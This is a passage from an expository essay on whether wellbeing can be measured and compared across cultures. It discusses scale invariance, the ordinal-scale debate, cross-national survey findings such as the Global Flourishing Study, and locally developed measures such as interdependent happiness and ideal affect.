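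The six factors appeared almost everywhere, but each of the twelve questions needed an adjustment to its loading, intercept or amount of error in at least one country. The correlations between the factors also varied. In *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) summarise tests of the same index on the same round of data and add that every country needed at least one adjustment. They saw no clear pattern in which questions needed adjusting in which countries. The effect of age was clearer. The older people are, the more the question about physical health reveals about their overall health, and the less the question about mental health does.

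Most of the failures concerned the amount of random error. This matters less for comparisons of averages, because random error cancels out in a large sample, but it weakens correlations. The consistency of answers across the twelve questions was 0.75 in Nigeria and 0.94 in Japan. If flourishing had a true correlation of 0.50 with some perfectly measured quantity in both countries, a researcher would observe about 0.43 in Nigeria and 0.48 in Japan. This difference is much too small to explain the contrast between Hong Kong and Egypt.

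Padgett and colleagues consider different countries' figures only partly comparable. To study what predicts flourishing, they analyse each country separately and then average the results. This requires only that a question measures the same underlying thing in every country, even if it does so more precisely in some than in others.

### What the tests leave open

Invariance tests detect questions that are out of line with the others in the same scale, so they miss a habit that affects every question equally. Suppose people in Country B think it rude to complain and add half a point to every answer. If the loadings are equal, a model with equal intercepts and higher satisfaction in B will fit perfectly, and researchers will report that people in B are more satisfied. Alignment would give the same wrong result, because it selects the solution in which most intercepts match.

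Researchers can try to measure such a habit by describing an imaginary person, such as Brother Tomas, and asking everyone to rate how satisfied he is with his life. If people in B rate him half a point higher than people in A, that could explain the half point they add to their own scores. But people in B may think more highly of monastic life, in which case correcting their scores would remove a real difference in how the two countries judge lives.

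A single question is a more basic problem, because there are no others to compare it with. Official statistics on life satisfaction usually come from one question, like the one Tomas answered with a 9. Padgett and colleagues point out that the Global Flourishing Study also measures nearly all its outcomes with one question each, which makes their invariance hard to assess.

Invariance also doesn't show that a scale covers what matters. Five questions about how well people sleep might have the same pattern, loadings and intercepts in all 65 countries, but that wouldn't show that wellbeing is good sleep. Ed Diener and colleagues developed the Satisfaction With Life Scale with American students and elderly people. Translators of such scales try to stay close to the original, often by having a second person translate their version back into English and comparing the two. A closer translation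 makes the scale more likely to pass, because every version then has the same idea of what being satisfied with one's life means. A scale with no question about families can still pass in a country where people think a good life depends chiefly on peace within the family.

The flourishing index covers more topics, but its developers also chose them in advance. Zambelli and colleagues mention the criticism that such measures focus on what happens inside individuals and overlook history and the distribution of power. More invariance tests on the same twelve questions can't show whether that criticism is right.

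Failing a test is also ambiguous. People in the two countries may understand a good life differently, but a clumsy translation or an unusually young sample could produce the same result. Both failures and passes are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem about whether other observers would share the concept of wellbeing.

### Whether the answers fix the order of averages

All these models treat the steps between answers as equal, so moving from 3 to 4 counts as much as moving from 6 to 7. Swami and colleagues had planned to use a method that does not assume this, but they couldn't because it requires the same number of answer options in every country, and their data mixed five-option and seven-option scales.

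The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that the assumption matters a great deal. People's answers can be ranked, since "very happy" is more than "pretty happy", but they don't show how far apart the ranks are. The invented figures below show how the size of these gaps can change which of two countries is happier on average, even if everybody in both uses the words the same way.

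| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count 1, 2, 3 | Average if they count 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Country B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.35 |

Country A has the higher average if the steps between answers are equal, but B does if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as large as the one below it. Renumbering the answers could not reverse the order if A had both a smaller share of people in the bottom category and a larger share in the top one. Bond and Lang argue that even this would not show that A is happier on average, because people who give the same answer aren't equally happy. The "very happy" people in B might be ecstatic, while those in A might be barely happy enough to choose that answer.

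Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each country. They can then estimate its average and its spread from the answers. Suppose they find an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in A, and an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in B. Country A is ahead. But the answers fit equally well if true happiness is an exponential function of the quantity with the bell curve, so that differences near the top count for more. The average is then e raised to the power of the old average plus half the squared standard deviation:

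- Country A: e^(0.5 + 1/2) = e^1.00, or 2.72
- Country B: e^(0.4 + 1.44/2) = e^1.12, or 3.06

Now B is ahead, because its wider spread gives it more people at the top, where happiness counts for more. Bond and Lang show that a transformation of this kind can reverse the order whenever the two spreads differ. They examined nine prominent topics in happiness research and found they could reverse the standard results with transformations they considered plausible.

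Some economists, including Le-Yu Chen and colleagues in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022), reply that researchers should compare medians. Stretching the scale changes the median person's score but not who that person is, so if A's median is higher than B's, it stays higher under every such transformation. In the example above, the median person in both countries answers "pretty happy", so the researcher still needs a model such as the bell curve to tell the countries apart. A ministry that cares about the worst-off may also want to know more than the median.

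Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik accept that transforming a happiness scale can mathematically reverse a result, but they dispute that such reversals are plausible in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020). A reversal often requires people to use the scale very unevenly, so that some steps represent many times as much happiness as others. Kaiser and Vendrik argue from earlier research that people treat the steps as roughly equal. In German survey data, they found that the associations between happiness and most standard characteristics, such as income and employment, either could not be reversed or could be reversed only by an unlikely transformation.

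Kaiser and Andrew Oswald's *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022) looked at behaviour instead, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave them later, and the chance of leaving fell almost in a straight line as the score rose. A single score also predicted these decisions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

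This is good evidence that the scores carry information, and it makes wildly uneven steps less likely, but it doesn't prove that the steps are equal. The relationship between scores and leaving could be a straight line even if the steps in feeling were unequal, if larger steps had proportionately less effect on the decision to leave. The study also compares people within each country, so Germans and Australians could both show a straight line and still mean different things by a 7.

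Bond and Lang's objection threatens rankings of countries, especially countries with similar scores, more than correlations between measures. Renumbering the answers while keeping them in order doesn't change which of two people gave the higher answer. So if people who rate their satisfaction highly also tend to report purpose and good moods, that pattern will remain.

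## What surveys of many countries find

Researchers use international surveys to study whether the same conditions, such as income or friendship, are linked to wellbeing in every country, and whether different measures of wellbeing rank countries in the same order. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. Suppose that in both Country A and Country B, people who have somebody to rely on score one point higher than others on satisfaction and on meaning. A could still average 7 for satisfaction and 6 for meaning, while B averages 6 and 7, so A would rank higher on satisfaction and B on meaning. Conversely, A could score higher than B on every measure even if money made a large difference to people in A and none to people in B.

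### Conditions that go with wellbeing

Much of the evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in most of the world's countries. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst life they could have and 10 the best, and to say which step they are on. Researchers call the answer a life evaluation. Gallup also asks whether people felt certain emotions, such as enjoyment, worry or sadness, during much of the previous day.

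Louis Tay and Ed Diener used these answers in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), which covers about 60,000 people in 123 countries. They looked at six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery, and control over one's own time. People who met more of these needs tended to have higher wellbeing in every region of the world. But food and shelter were most closely associated with life evaluation, while social support and respect were most closely associated with pleasant feelings.

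The word "produce" is too strong, because each person was interviewed only once. Some of the association with pleasant feelings also comes from the questions themselves, because Tay and Diener counted having felt love the day before as a sign of social support. This overlap doesn't affect the link between food and life evaluation, which is probably their firmest result.

The World Happiness Report, an annual publication based on the ladder question, compares whole countries. Its researchers predict each country's average life evaluation from six things: income per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Together these account for more than three-quarters of the variation across countries and years. In editions from 2018 to 2020, the estimates were roughly as follows, with the other five conditions held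 constant:

| Difference between two countries | Difference in average life evaluation |
|---|---|
| One has twice the income per person | 0.2 |
| 10 percentage points more people have someone to count on | 0.2 |
| 10 percentage points more people are satisfied with their freedom | 0.1 |
| Healthy life expectancy is one year longer | 0.03 |

Income matters more than it might seem from the first row, because some countries are more than 16 times as rich as others. Sixteen times the income is four doublings, which would add between 0.8 and 0.9 points. In the same editions, though, income and life expectancy added almost nothing to predictions of how often people felt pleasant or unpleasant emotions.

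This model is limited evidence that the same conditions matter everywhere. Gallup asks the same people about support, freedom and the ladder question, so a national habit of answering cheerfully would raise all their answers together. The model also estimates a single effect of each condition for all countries, so it could fit well even if support mattered twice as much in some countries as in others.

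*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) analysed each country separately, using the first round of answers to the twelve flourishing questions described earlier. Gallup collected most of these answers in 2023. The table shows differences in the average of the twelve answers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Groups compared | All countries combined | Largest difference | Smallest difference |
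|---|---|---|---|
| Employed and unemployed | 0.69 | 1.50 (United States) | 0.09 (Kenya) |
| Married and divorced | 0.49 | 0.92 (Israel) | 0.10 (Argentina) |
| Attends religious services more than weekly and never attends | 0.81 | 2.33 (Hong Kong) | 0.15 (India) |

The first group scores higher in every case, but the size of its lead varies greatly. Being unemployed may mean something different in Kenya, where many people make a living from informal work. Other differences reverse in some countries. Married people score higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India (by 0.39) and Tanzania (by 0.35). People with more education score higher in most countries, but lower in Hong Kong and Australia.

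Childhood abuse had one of the most consistent associations. Adults who said they were abused as children scored 0.34 points lower on average, after adjusting for other parts of their childhood such as health and family finances, and the difference varied little between countries. Unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were, which could bias this result. The researchers calculate that the bias would have to be at least as strong as the association itself to explain all of it.

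### High satisfaction with little money

National polls mostly reach people who live in a cash economy. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people who largely do not, from Indigenous peoples and other local communities at 19 sites around the world. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Most of the sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a year per person, and about a third of the households reported no cash income.

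The average across the sites was 6.8, which would be a good average for a rich country. Four sites averaged more than 8, above any country's average in the *World Happiness Report*. These scores are much higher than we would expect if money itself produced satisfaction.

These results are compatible with a strong link between income and life evaluation across countries. Someone without money in a city can't get food, shelter or much of a social life, but people in a village that grows its own food and builds its own houses can have all of these with almost no cash. Income would then be a good sign of whether people's needs are met in cities, but a poor one in such villages. This fits Tay and Diener's findings about food and shelter better than it fits any theory that money matters for its own sake.

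However, the 19 communities are not a random sample of the world's small societies, and some of them reported satisfaction much closer to the averages of poor countries. Galbraith and colleagues asked about satisfaction, whereas Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder. VanderWeele (2025), in *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*, mentions research showing that people often think about money and status when they answer the ladder question. A villager who is content with her life might still put herself on a low step if she pictures a rich family in the capital at the top. Nobody has shown that an 8 means the same thing in all 19 communities, and this is harder to establish there than between countries with large surveys.

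### Rankings by evaluation and by emotion

Finland comes first in the newest ranking by life evaluation, in *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland complete the top ten. As Scientific American points out, the report treats emotions as part of wellbeing but leaves them out of the ranking.

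The 2019 edition, which covered 156 countries, also listed their ranks for emotions. The figures are old, but they show how far the order can change:

| Country | Life evaluation | Pleasant emotions (1 = most) | Unpleasant emotions (1 = fewest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 41 | 10 |
| Costa Rica | 12 | 4 | 87 |
| Israel | 13 | 104 | 69 |
| Paraguay | 63 | 1 | 39 |

Finns rated their lives highest in the world and had fewer bad days than most people, but people in forty countries reported more enjoyment and laughter. Paraguay came first for pleasant emotions but only 63rd for life evaluation. Hedonists, who judge wellbeing by how good people feel, would therefore have good reason to consider Paraguay before Finland when asking where people live best.

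Costa Rica complicates that advice, because its people reported both a great deal of pleasant feeling and more unpleasant feeling than people in most countries. Its rank for affect balance depends on the size of those two differences, which ranks don't show. More surprisingly, Israelis placed themselves high on the ladder but reported less pleasant feeling than people in two-thirds of the countries, so their daily moods would hardly have predicted their life evaluations.

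Income explains some of the mismatch between life evaluation and feelings. According to *Wealth and happiness across the world* (Diener, 2010), income predicted life evaluation moderately well in the Gallup World Poll but predicted feelings much less well. A ranking by life evaluation will therefore tend to favour rich countries more than a ranking by feelings does.

The measures can also diverge over time. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average life evaluation rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41, according to Helliwell and colleagues. Yet unpleasant emotions became more common in every region of the world. A government that tracked only life evaluation could report progress while its citizens became more worried and sad. Differences in translation can't easily explain this result, because each country's questions stayed largely the same.

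### What the Global Flourishing Study adds

The Global Flourishing Study improves on the Gallup World Poll by asking about many more aspects of life and by surveying the same people every year instead of drawing a new sample. More than 150 scholars commented on the questionnaire during its development. Mainland China joined after the first round, bringing the study to 22 countries and one territory with about 64% of the world's population. It includes no low-income countries.

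Indonesia had the highest average on the twelve questions (8.10), followed by Israel (7.87), the Philippines (7.71), Mexico (7.64) and Poland (7.55). Britain (6.79), Turkey (6.32) and Japan (5.89) had the lowest averages, and the United States and Sweden were in the middle. Harvard Chan School's *Measuring a life well lived* reports that countries with higher national income tended to have slightly lower averages. It names Israel and Hong Kong as the only high-income places in the top half, but Poland was also in the top half, and the World Bank classes it as high-income.

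VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating these averages as a ranking, since people in different countries may understand the questions and scales differently. The order also depends heavily on what goes into the average. Two of the twelve questions are about worrying over bills, food, housing or safety, and the researchers published the averages both with and without them. It is possible to work out from these what people answered to the two questions alone:

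| | Ten other questions | Two questions on money and safety | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 4.9 | 7.64 (4th) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 4.0 | 7.02 (15th) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 4.1 | 6.87 (19th) |
| Hong Kong | 7.17 (16th) | 6.9 | 7.12 (11th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.4 | 7.10 (13th) |

Sweden moves from six places behind India to six places ahead of it when the score includes the two questions about financial security. Which country ranks higher therefore depends on whether financial security is part of wellbeing or only a means to it, and philosophers disagree about that. Differences in rank in the middle of the table mean little in any case, because only 0.18 points separate the countries in 9th and 17th place.

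Single measures differ more than the averages do. VanderWeele reports that, of the first 22 countries and territories, Sweden came second for life evaluation but 19th for meaning. Kenya, by contrast, ranked higher on purpose than on most other measures, and life satisfaction was among its lowest rankings. In general, people in richer countries reported higher life evaluations and more financial security, while people in middle-income countries reported more meaning, better relationships and more concern for others.

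Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener had found the same pattern in meaning in Gallup's data from 132 countries, in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014). They attributed much of it to religion, which is more important to people in poorer countries. VanderWeele and colleagues also suspect that declining religion explains much of the pattern, but say their data can't settle the matter.

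The wording of the questions may explain some of this pattern, a possibility that deserves more attention. Five of the six questions about meaning, character and relationships present a flattering statement, such as "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", and ask people how far they agree or how true it is of them. None of the questions on happiness, health or money has this form. If people in poorer countries are more likely to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, they will score higher on meaning, character and relationships, the three subjects on which richer countries seem to do badly. Gallup's question about meaning may have the same problem, since it asks for a yes or a no. Wording the questions on these subjects differently, and including some statements that flourishing people would reject, would help show how much of the pattern is real.

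Countries rank in yet another order on unpleasant feelings. Filipinos came third on the twelve questions, but depression and anxiety were among their worst results relative to other countries. The Japanese came last, but anxiety was among their best results relative to other countries. The researchers considered whether Japanese people simply avoid the ends of a scale from 0 to 10, but doubt that this fully explains the low scores, because Japan also did badly on questions with only two possible answers. Even two measures of mental health disagreed in Tanzania, where people rated their mental health highly compared with other countries but did badly on feeling depressed.

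### Blanchflower's criticism and the reply

The economist David Blanchflower, who has studied happiness data for decades, thinks the Global Flourishing Study has added little. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), he counts 100 papers by the same group of researchers and says that the nine he reviewed mostly repeat figures from the other 91. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues reply in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026) that the single-country papers bring together results that readers would otherwise have to find in dozens of long supplements. They accept that a badly chosen question would affect every country in the study, and that reviewers should not give the study too much weight. Because the 100 papers are based on the same set of answers, their findings are not independent.

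Blanchflower's second criticism is that Gallup interviewed some people by phone and had others answer online. He pools five countries that used both methods and reports that life evaluation by phone falls from 6.25 among people under 25 to a low of 6.10 at ages 35 to 44, then rises again. Online, he reports, it rises almost steadily with age, from 6.77 to 7.28 at ages 65 to 74. He suspects that young people in particular present themselves more favourably to an interviewer.

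There are two reasons to doubt this comparison. By his count, the five countries had about 17,400 phone interviews and 8,900 online ones, but he prints a sample size of 9,084 for the phone results and 17,405 for the online results, so either the sizes or the column headings seem to have been swapped. If the headings are wrong, life evaluation rose with age in the phone interviews rather than the online ones. The comparison is also partly between Poles and Filipinos, because more than half of the phone interviews were in Poland and nearly half of the online ones were in the Philippines.

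Blanchflower cites better evidence from other work in Asia and the Middle East. Young people there reported better feelings than their elders by phone and worse ones online, while answers about exercise and smoking did not differ in this way. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the method probably affects the results, but say it is hard to tell by how much, because Gallup relied more on phones in poorer countries and for older people. This difference in method also makes the comparison between rich and poor countries harder to trust.

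The researchers disagree most about whether there are many kinds of wellbeing. Blanchflower suggests that most of the questions measure nearly the same thing and that two variables might be enough, one for good feelings and one for bad. In the United States, for example, a sense of belonging rises from 5.89 among the youngest adults to 8.67 among people over 80, while the share of people with signs of depression falls from 45% to 9%. Nearly all of the first 34 measures in the American paper follow one of these two patterns.

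VanderWeele and colleagues reply with cases in which the patterns differ. People in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly but report less meaning. In many countries, ratings of physical health fall with age while satisfaction rises. Adults who were abused as children report lower wellbeing on most measures, but they volunteer more and report more experiences of beauty. The volunteering is weak evidence that measures of wellbeing disagree, because people can help others without doing well themselves. The difference between life evaluation and meaning is much stronger evidence, because both are plausibly part of wellbeing.

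Both sides can be right about their own examples, because Blanchflower compares age groups within a country, while the study's strongest evidence comes from comparing countries. Many measures can rise together as Americans get older even though Swedes rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another. Someone with only American data could reasonably conclude that one or two variables capture nearly everything about wellbeing, but would then be unable to say whether Swedes or Kenyans are doing better.

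## Ideas of wellbeing that standard scales leave out

Surveys can compare Swedes and Kenyans only on what researchers thought to ask about. Most cross-cultural studies take a scale developed in one place, usually the United States, and use it elsewhere. Psychologists call this an etic approach. In an emic approach, researchers start from local ideas about a good life and write new questions based on them.

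Only an emic approach, which starts from a culture's own ideas of wellbeing, can reveal a dimension that a scale leaves out. A scale with no questions about the family can pass every test of invariance even where people think a good life depends on family peace, and no analysis of the answers could show the omission.

A local scale may measure the same thing as a standard one in different words, so researchers need to give both to the same people to check. Universalists, who think wellbeing is much the same everywhere, point out that local scales usually correlate strongly with standard ones, and that people almost everywhere value some of the things local scales include.

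A local wellbeing scale can correlate strongly with a standard one and still measure something the standard one doesn't. A better test is whether the local scale improves predictions made from the standard scale alone. Suppose the two correlate at 0.79, and the standard scale correlates at 0.40 with trust in neighbours. If the local scale were related to trust only through what it shares with the standard one, it would correlate with trust at 0.79 × 0.40, or about 0.32. A correlation of 0.45 would suggest that the local scale also measures something related to trust that the standard one leaves out.

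There are more ordinary explanations, however. Two noisy measures of the same thing predict better together than either does alone, so adding the local scale might only reduce the noise. Another possibility is that the local scale contains a question about neighbours.

### Three reasons to value family harmony

Even a local scale that passes this test may not reflect a different idea of wellbeing. Imagine that Lena enjoys her work, feels good most days and is satisfied with her life. Her brothers haven't spoken to each other for years, which doesn't bother her. Three of her neighbours all say that harmony in the family is very important, but for different reasons:

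| What the neighbour thinks about family harmony | Is Lena doing well? |
|---|---|
| It is part of doing well | Not entirely, whatever she feels |
| It usually makes people happier | Yes, because the quarrel hasn't affected her |
| It matters more than one's own wellbeing | Yes, but she should try to end the quarrel anyway |

The neighbour who counts family harmony as part of doing well disagrees with the other two about what wellbeing is. Those two could accept any standard theory of wellbeing. One has a view about what produces it, and the other thinks some goals matter more. Only a disagreement about what wellbeing is directly affects whether people share the concept, but all three neighbours would give the same answer to a survey that asked how important family harmony is.

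Many cross-cultural studies are about what produces wellbeing. *Pleasure, meaning or spirituality*, for example, compares 2,615 people in 12 countries and finds that pursuing meaning predicts life satisfaction better than pursuing pleasure or spirituality does. Even if pleasure had mattered more in France and meaning more in India, people in the two countries could still have had the same idea of wellbeing, because the outcome was life satisfaction in both.

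### Words for happiness

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka doubts that people in different countries are answering the same question when asked how happy they are. In *"Happiness" in Cross-Linguistic and Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2004), she argues that many languages have no exact equivalent of the English word "happy". English speakers can be happy with something as minor as a seating plan, but the nearest words in German, French and Russian usually describe a rarer and more intense feeling. A German and an American in the same mood might therefore answer differently.

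"Satisfied" raises a similar problem. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, trace it to a Latin word for doing enough, and associate it with meeting one's desires. Buddhist teaching recommends freeing oneself from desires instead. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues compared dictionary definitions of happiness from 30 nations in *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (2013). Most included good luck or favourable circumstances, a meaning that American English has largely lost.

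These differences are a serious problem for comparing averages, but a missing word doesn't prove that people lack the concept. English has no everyday single word for the day after tomorrow, yet English speakers still plan for it. Wierzbicka herself holds that every language has words for simple ideas such as "good", "feel", "want" and "live". If she is right, people anywhere could explain to each other what they mean by a life that is going well, though it might take several sentences.

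Interviews for the Global Flourishing Study give some idea of how well people understand translated questions. In 2021, before the main survey, Gallup's interviewers phoned people in 22 countries and read them draft questions. After some of these they asked, "In your own words, what is this question asking?" Researchers analysed the replies of 116 people, about five per country, to five questions.

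For each question, more than 95% of people gave a description that matched it. One question was about whether the things people do in life are worthwhile. In many countries, people took it to be about doing something valuable or useful, for themselves or others. Kenyans also described satisfaction and being content, which are closer to what a life satisfaction question measures. Another question was about giving up some happiness now for more later. People in almost every country described a sacrifice, but Egyptians' answers varied so much that the researchers couldn't agree on a common theme.

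This is encouraging evidence that the questions make sense in many places. It doesn't answer Wierzbicka's objection, because none of the five questions asked how happy or satisfied people were. The researchers also read the replies in English, so translation may have obscured the differences she describes.

### Interdependent happiness

The best-known local scale comes from Japan. In *Interdependent Happiness*, Hitokoto and Uchida (2015) argue that Western scales treat happiness as a private achievement, whereas people in Japan often see it as shared with others. Their scale has nine statements, such as "I believe that I and those around me are happy", covering harmony with other people, freedom from worry and disruption, and doing about as well as those around you. A cultural psychologist and two graduate students came up with the statements rather than drawing them from interviews with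 the public, so even this scale reflects experts' views of what Japanese people think.

Among just over 200 Japanese students, the scale had a correlation of 0.61 with life satisfaction. This rises to about 0.73 after correcting for random error, using the scale's reliability in a second group of students. Margolis and colleagues' eudaimonia scale had almost the same corrected correlation with life satisfaction (0.72).

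Hitokoto and Uchida then tested how well the scale and a self-esteem questionnaire predicted subjective wellbeing. The figures below show how many standard deviations subjective wellbeing rises when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

| | Interdependent happiness | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| 287 Japanese students | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 102 American students | 0.40 | 0.52 |

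Among 1,078 working adults in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States, a three-question version of the interdependent happiness scale predicted life satisfaction better than self-esteem did in all four countries. Interdependent happiness therefore doesn't seem to matter only in East Asia, although the difference between the two predictors was statistically clear only in Japan.

These studies all used a standard measure as the outcome, so they don't show that standard scales leave anything out. The better a local scale predicts life satisfaction, the more it overlaps with what standard scales already measure.

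The largest comparison of the Japanese scale with an American one mostly supports the universalists. In *Happiness around the world*, Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave both scales to 15,368 people in 63 countries, most of them students. The American scale has four questions, including one that asks people how happy they are compared with their peers. With random error removed, the two scales correlated at 0.79. Margolis and colleagues found the same correlation between hedonic wellbeing and life satisfaction, so the Japanese and American scales agree about as closely as two scales based on different Western theories.

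The correlation was positive in every country, but it ranged from 0.31 in Indonesia and 0.36 in Uganda to 0.97 in Hungary. The American scale's reliability also varied more, from 0.59 in Senegal to 0.94 in Britain, compared with 0.74 in Uganda to 0.90 in Peru for the Japanese scale. Gardiner and colleagues suggest that the American idea of happiness is less coherent in some countries. If so, correcting for low reliability could hide a real mismatch.

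One American question causes part of the trouble. It describes people who are generally not very happy and asks how well the description fits, so a happy person has to choose a low number. In Kenya, Pakistan and Vietnam, the answers were almost unrelated to those to the other three questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the scale's common factor also accounts for less of the variation in the other three questions in Kenya (an average of 56%) than in Britain (84%).

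A few studies have tested whether interdependent happiness predicts anything that life satisfaction doesn't. In Japan, *Determinants of Interdependent Happiness Focusing on the Role of Social Capital* reports that reliance on institutions and norms of returning favours predicted interdependent happiness but not life satisfaction. A sense of belonging to society was the strongest predictor of interdependent happiness, but that is close to what the scale asks about. Reliance on institutions is better evidence because it is further from the scale's wording. Among 80 working adults in Thailand, people of higher social class reported less interdependent happiness but not less personal happiness. The sample is small, but noise in a measure of personal happiness could not produce a relationship in the opposite direction.

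Mosca, Maricchiolo and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that the Interdependent Happiness Scale is "not redundant" with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, though the two are closely related. What it measures beyond life satisfaction is less clear, since Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Qualities Evaluation of the Interdependent Happiness Scale*, describe earlier findings about its properties as inconsistent.

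Eudaimonic scales may also already measure some of this extra part, since Ryff's covers good relations with others. When Hitokoto and Uchida controlled for a short version of her questions on relationships, and for another Japanese scale covering gratitude and peaceful detachment, interdependent happiness still predicted subjective wellbeing in Japan and the United States. But the short version was unreliable, so controlling for it can't have removed all the overlap between Ryff's scale and the interdependent happiness scale.

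Universalists are therefore right about the common core, but life satisfaction scales seem to leave out something about people's place among others. It is harder to say whether Japanese respondents count this as part of wellbeing or as a source of it, because someone who agrees that she makes the people close to her happy could mean either.

### Balance, harmony and calm

Researchers often associate balance and harmony with East Asia. Tim Lomas and colleagues tested this in the *World Happiness Report 2022*, using questions that Gallup added to its World Poll in 2020. People in 116 countries said whether the various parts of their lives were in balance, whether they felt at peace with their lives, and whether they preferred a calm or an exciting life.

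More than 70% of respondents preferred a calm life, and calm was the more common choice in all but a few countries. People in rich Western countries, rather than East Asia, reported balance and peace most often. Antonella Delle Fave and colleagues had earlier asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries, none of them in East Asia, to define happiness. Gardiner and colleagues report that harmony was the most universal definition.

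These results support the claim that people almost everywhere value balance and calm, but they are a poor defence of the standard scales. If people everywhere regard harmony as part of a good life, a scale without it leaves something out everywhere, including in its country of origin. The concept of wellbeing could be widely shared even if the usual measures of it are incomplete.

Lomas and colleagues also found that people with more balance and peace rated their lives higher on Gallup's ladder. As with the early Japanese results, a link with the ladder can't show that the ladder misses anything. The Swedish psychologist Oscar Kjell and his colleagues came closer to a proper test in *The Harmony in Life Scale Complements the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2016). They gave people five statements about harmony along with the five about satisfaction, and harmony explained more of the differences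 in stress, anxiety and depression than satisfaction did.

So a harmony scale does predict something extra, though partly because anxiety and stress are themselves a lack of calm. A hedonist could also say that affect scales already measure harmony if they count calm as a pleasant feeling. The OECD's list includes calm, but the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule omits it, and its pleasant items are mostly energetic ones, such as "excited" and "enthusiastic".

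### The feelings people want to have

Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, distinguishes the feelings people have from the feelings they would like to have, which she calls ideal affect. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung asked students how often they felt various emotions and how often they would ideally feel them. European Americans wanted excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese students did, and wanted calm less.

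This is compatible with the Gallup results, because most Americans could prefer a calm life to an exciting one and still want more excitement than people in Hong Kong do. The differences also don't divide simply between individualist and collectivist cultures. Gardiner and colleagues mention a study in which Mexicans, whose culture also emphasises close relationships, preferred more energetic feelings than Hong Kong Chinese people did.

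Suppose Mia rates her excitement at 8 and her calm at 3, while Jun rates excitement at 3 and calm at 8. Mia would score five points higher than Jun on a scale that covers only energetic feelings, but both would score 5.5 on a scale that averages the two. If Mia wants excitement and Jun wants calm, the equal score seems fairer to both. The choice of items can therefore make one culture look happier than another even if everyone reports their feelings accurately.

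Ideal affect also predicts some things that actual feelings don't. In *Choosing a Physician Depends on How You Want to Feel* (2014), Tamara Sims, Tsai and colleagues had people choose between a doctor who promoted an energetic way of living and one who promoted a calm way of living. People who wanted more excitement tended to choose the first, and those who wanted more calm tended to choose the second. How excited or calm they actually felt made no detectable difference to their choice.

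Tsai's 2006 study also compared the gap between ideal and actual feelings with symptoms of depression. European Americans had more symptoms if they felt less excited than they wanted to, and Hong Kong Chinese students had more if they felt less calm than they wanted to. These results are suggestive, but the gap partly reflects how little excitement or calm a person feels, which could go with depression whatever that person wants to feel.

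What these findings imply about the concept of wellbeing depends on one's theory of it. A desire theorist could say that wellbeing is the same thing for Mia and Jun, getting what one wants, though they want different things. A hedonist could say that both enjoy themselves but take pleasure in different feelings. Only someone who thinks that calm is better than excitement, even for a person who prefers excitement, would disagree with both theorists about what wellbeing is. Tsai's questions don't cover that view.

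### How satisfied is ideal, and whose satisfaction counts?

Krys and colleagues question whether people want as much satisfaction as possible. They reanalysed answers from 12,819 people in 49 countries and 7,167 people in an older study of 41 countries. Participants completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale twice, once for themselves and once as they thought an ideal person would.

In the larger study, 97% of people set their ideal satisfaction on the satisfied side of the scale, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum and didn't wish to be more satisfied. Countries with higher ideals also had higher actual satisfaction, with correlations of 0.83 in the newer data and 0.68 in the older. After controlling for actual satisfaction, ideals were still higher in richer, more democratic, better educated and more technologically advanced countries.

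The wording makes these results hard to interpret because participants in the newer study had to imagine an "ideal or perfect person". The scale includes the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Brother Tomas might say that a perfect monk would disagree because humility requires him to see his faults, without meaning that being satisfied is bad for anyone.

*How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, suggests that many people prefer moderation. The researchers asked people in 27 countries to choose their ideal levels of happiness, health, freedom, intelligence and several other goods. People in cultures that emphasise change and contradiction, such as those of East Asia, chose lower levels of all of them. It would be strange to infer that these people have a different concept of health, and their lower ideal for happiness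 is no better evidence that they have a different concept of wellbeing.

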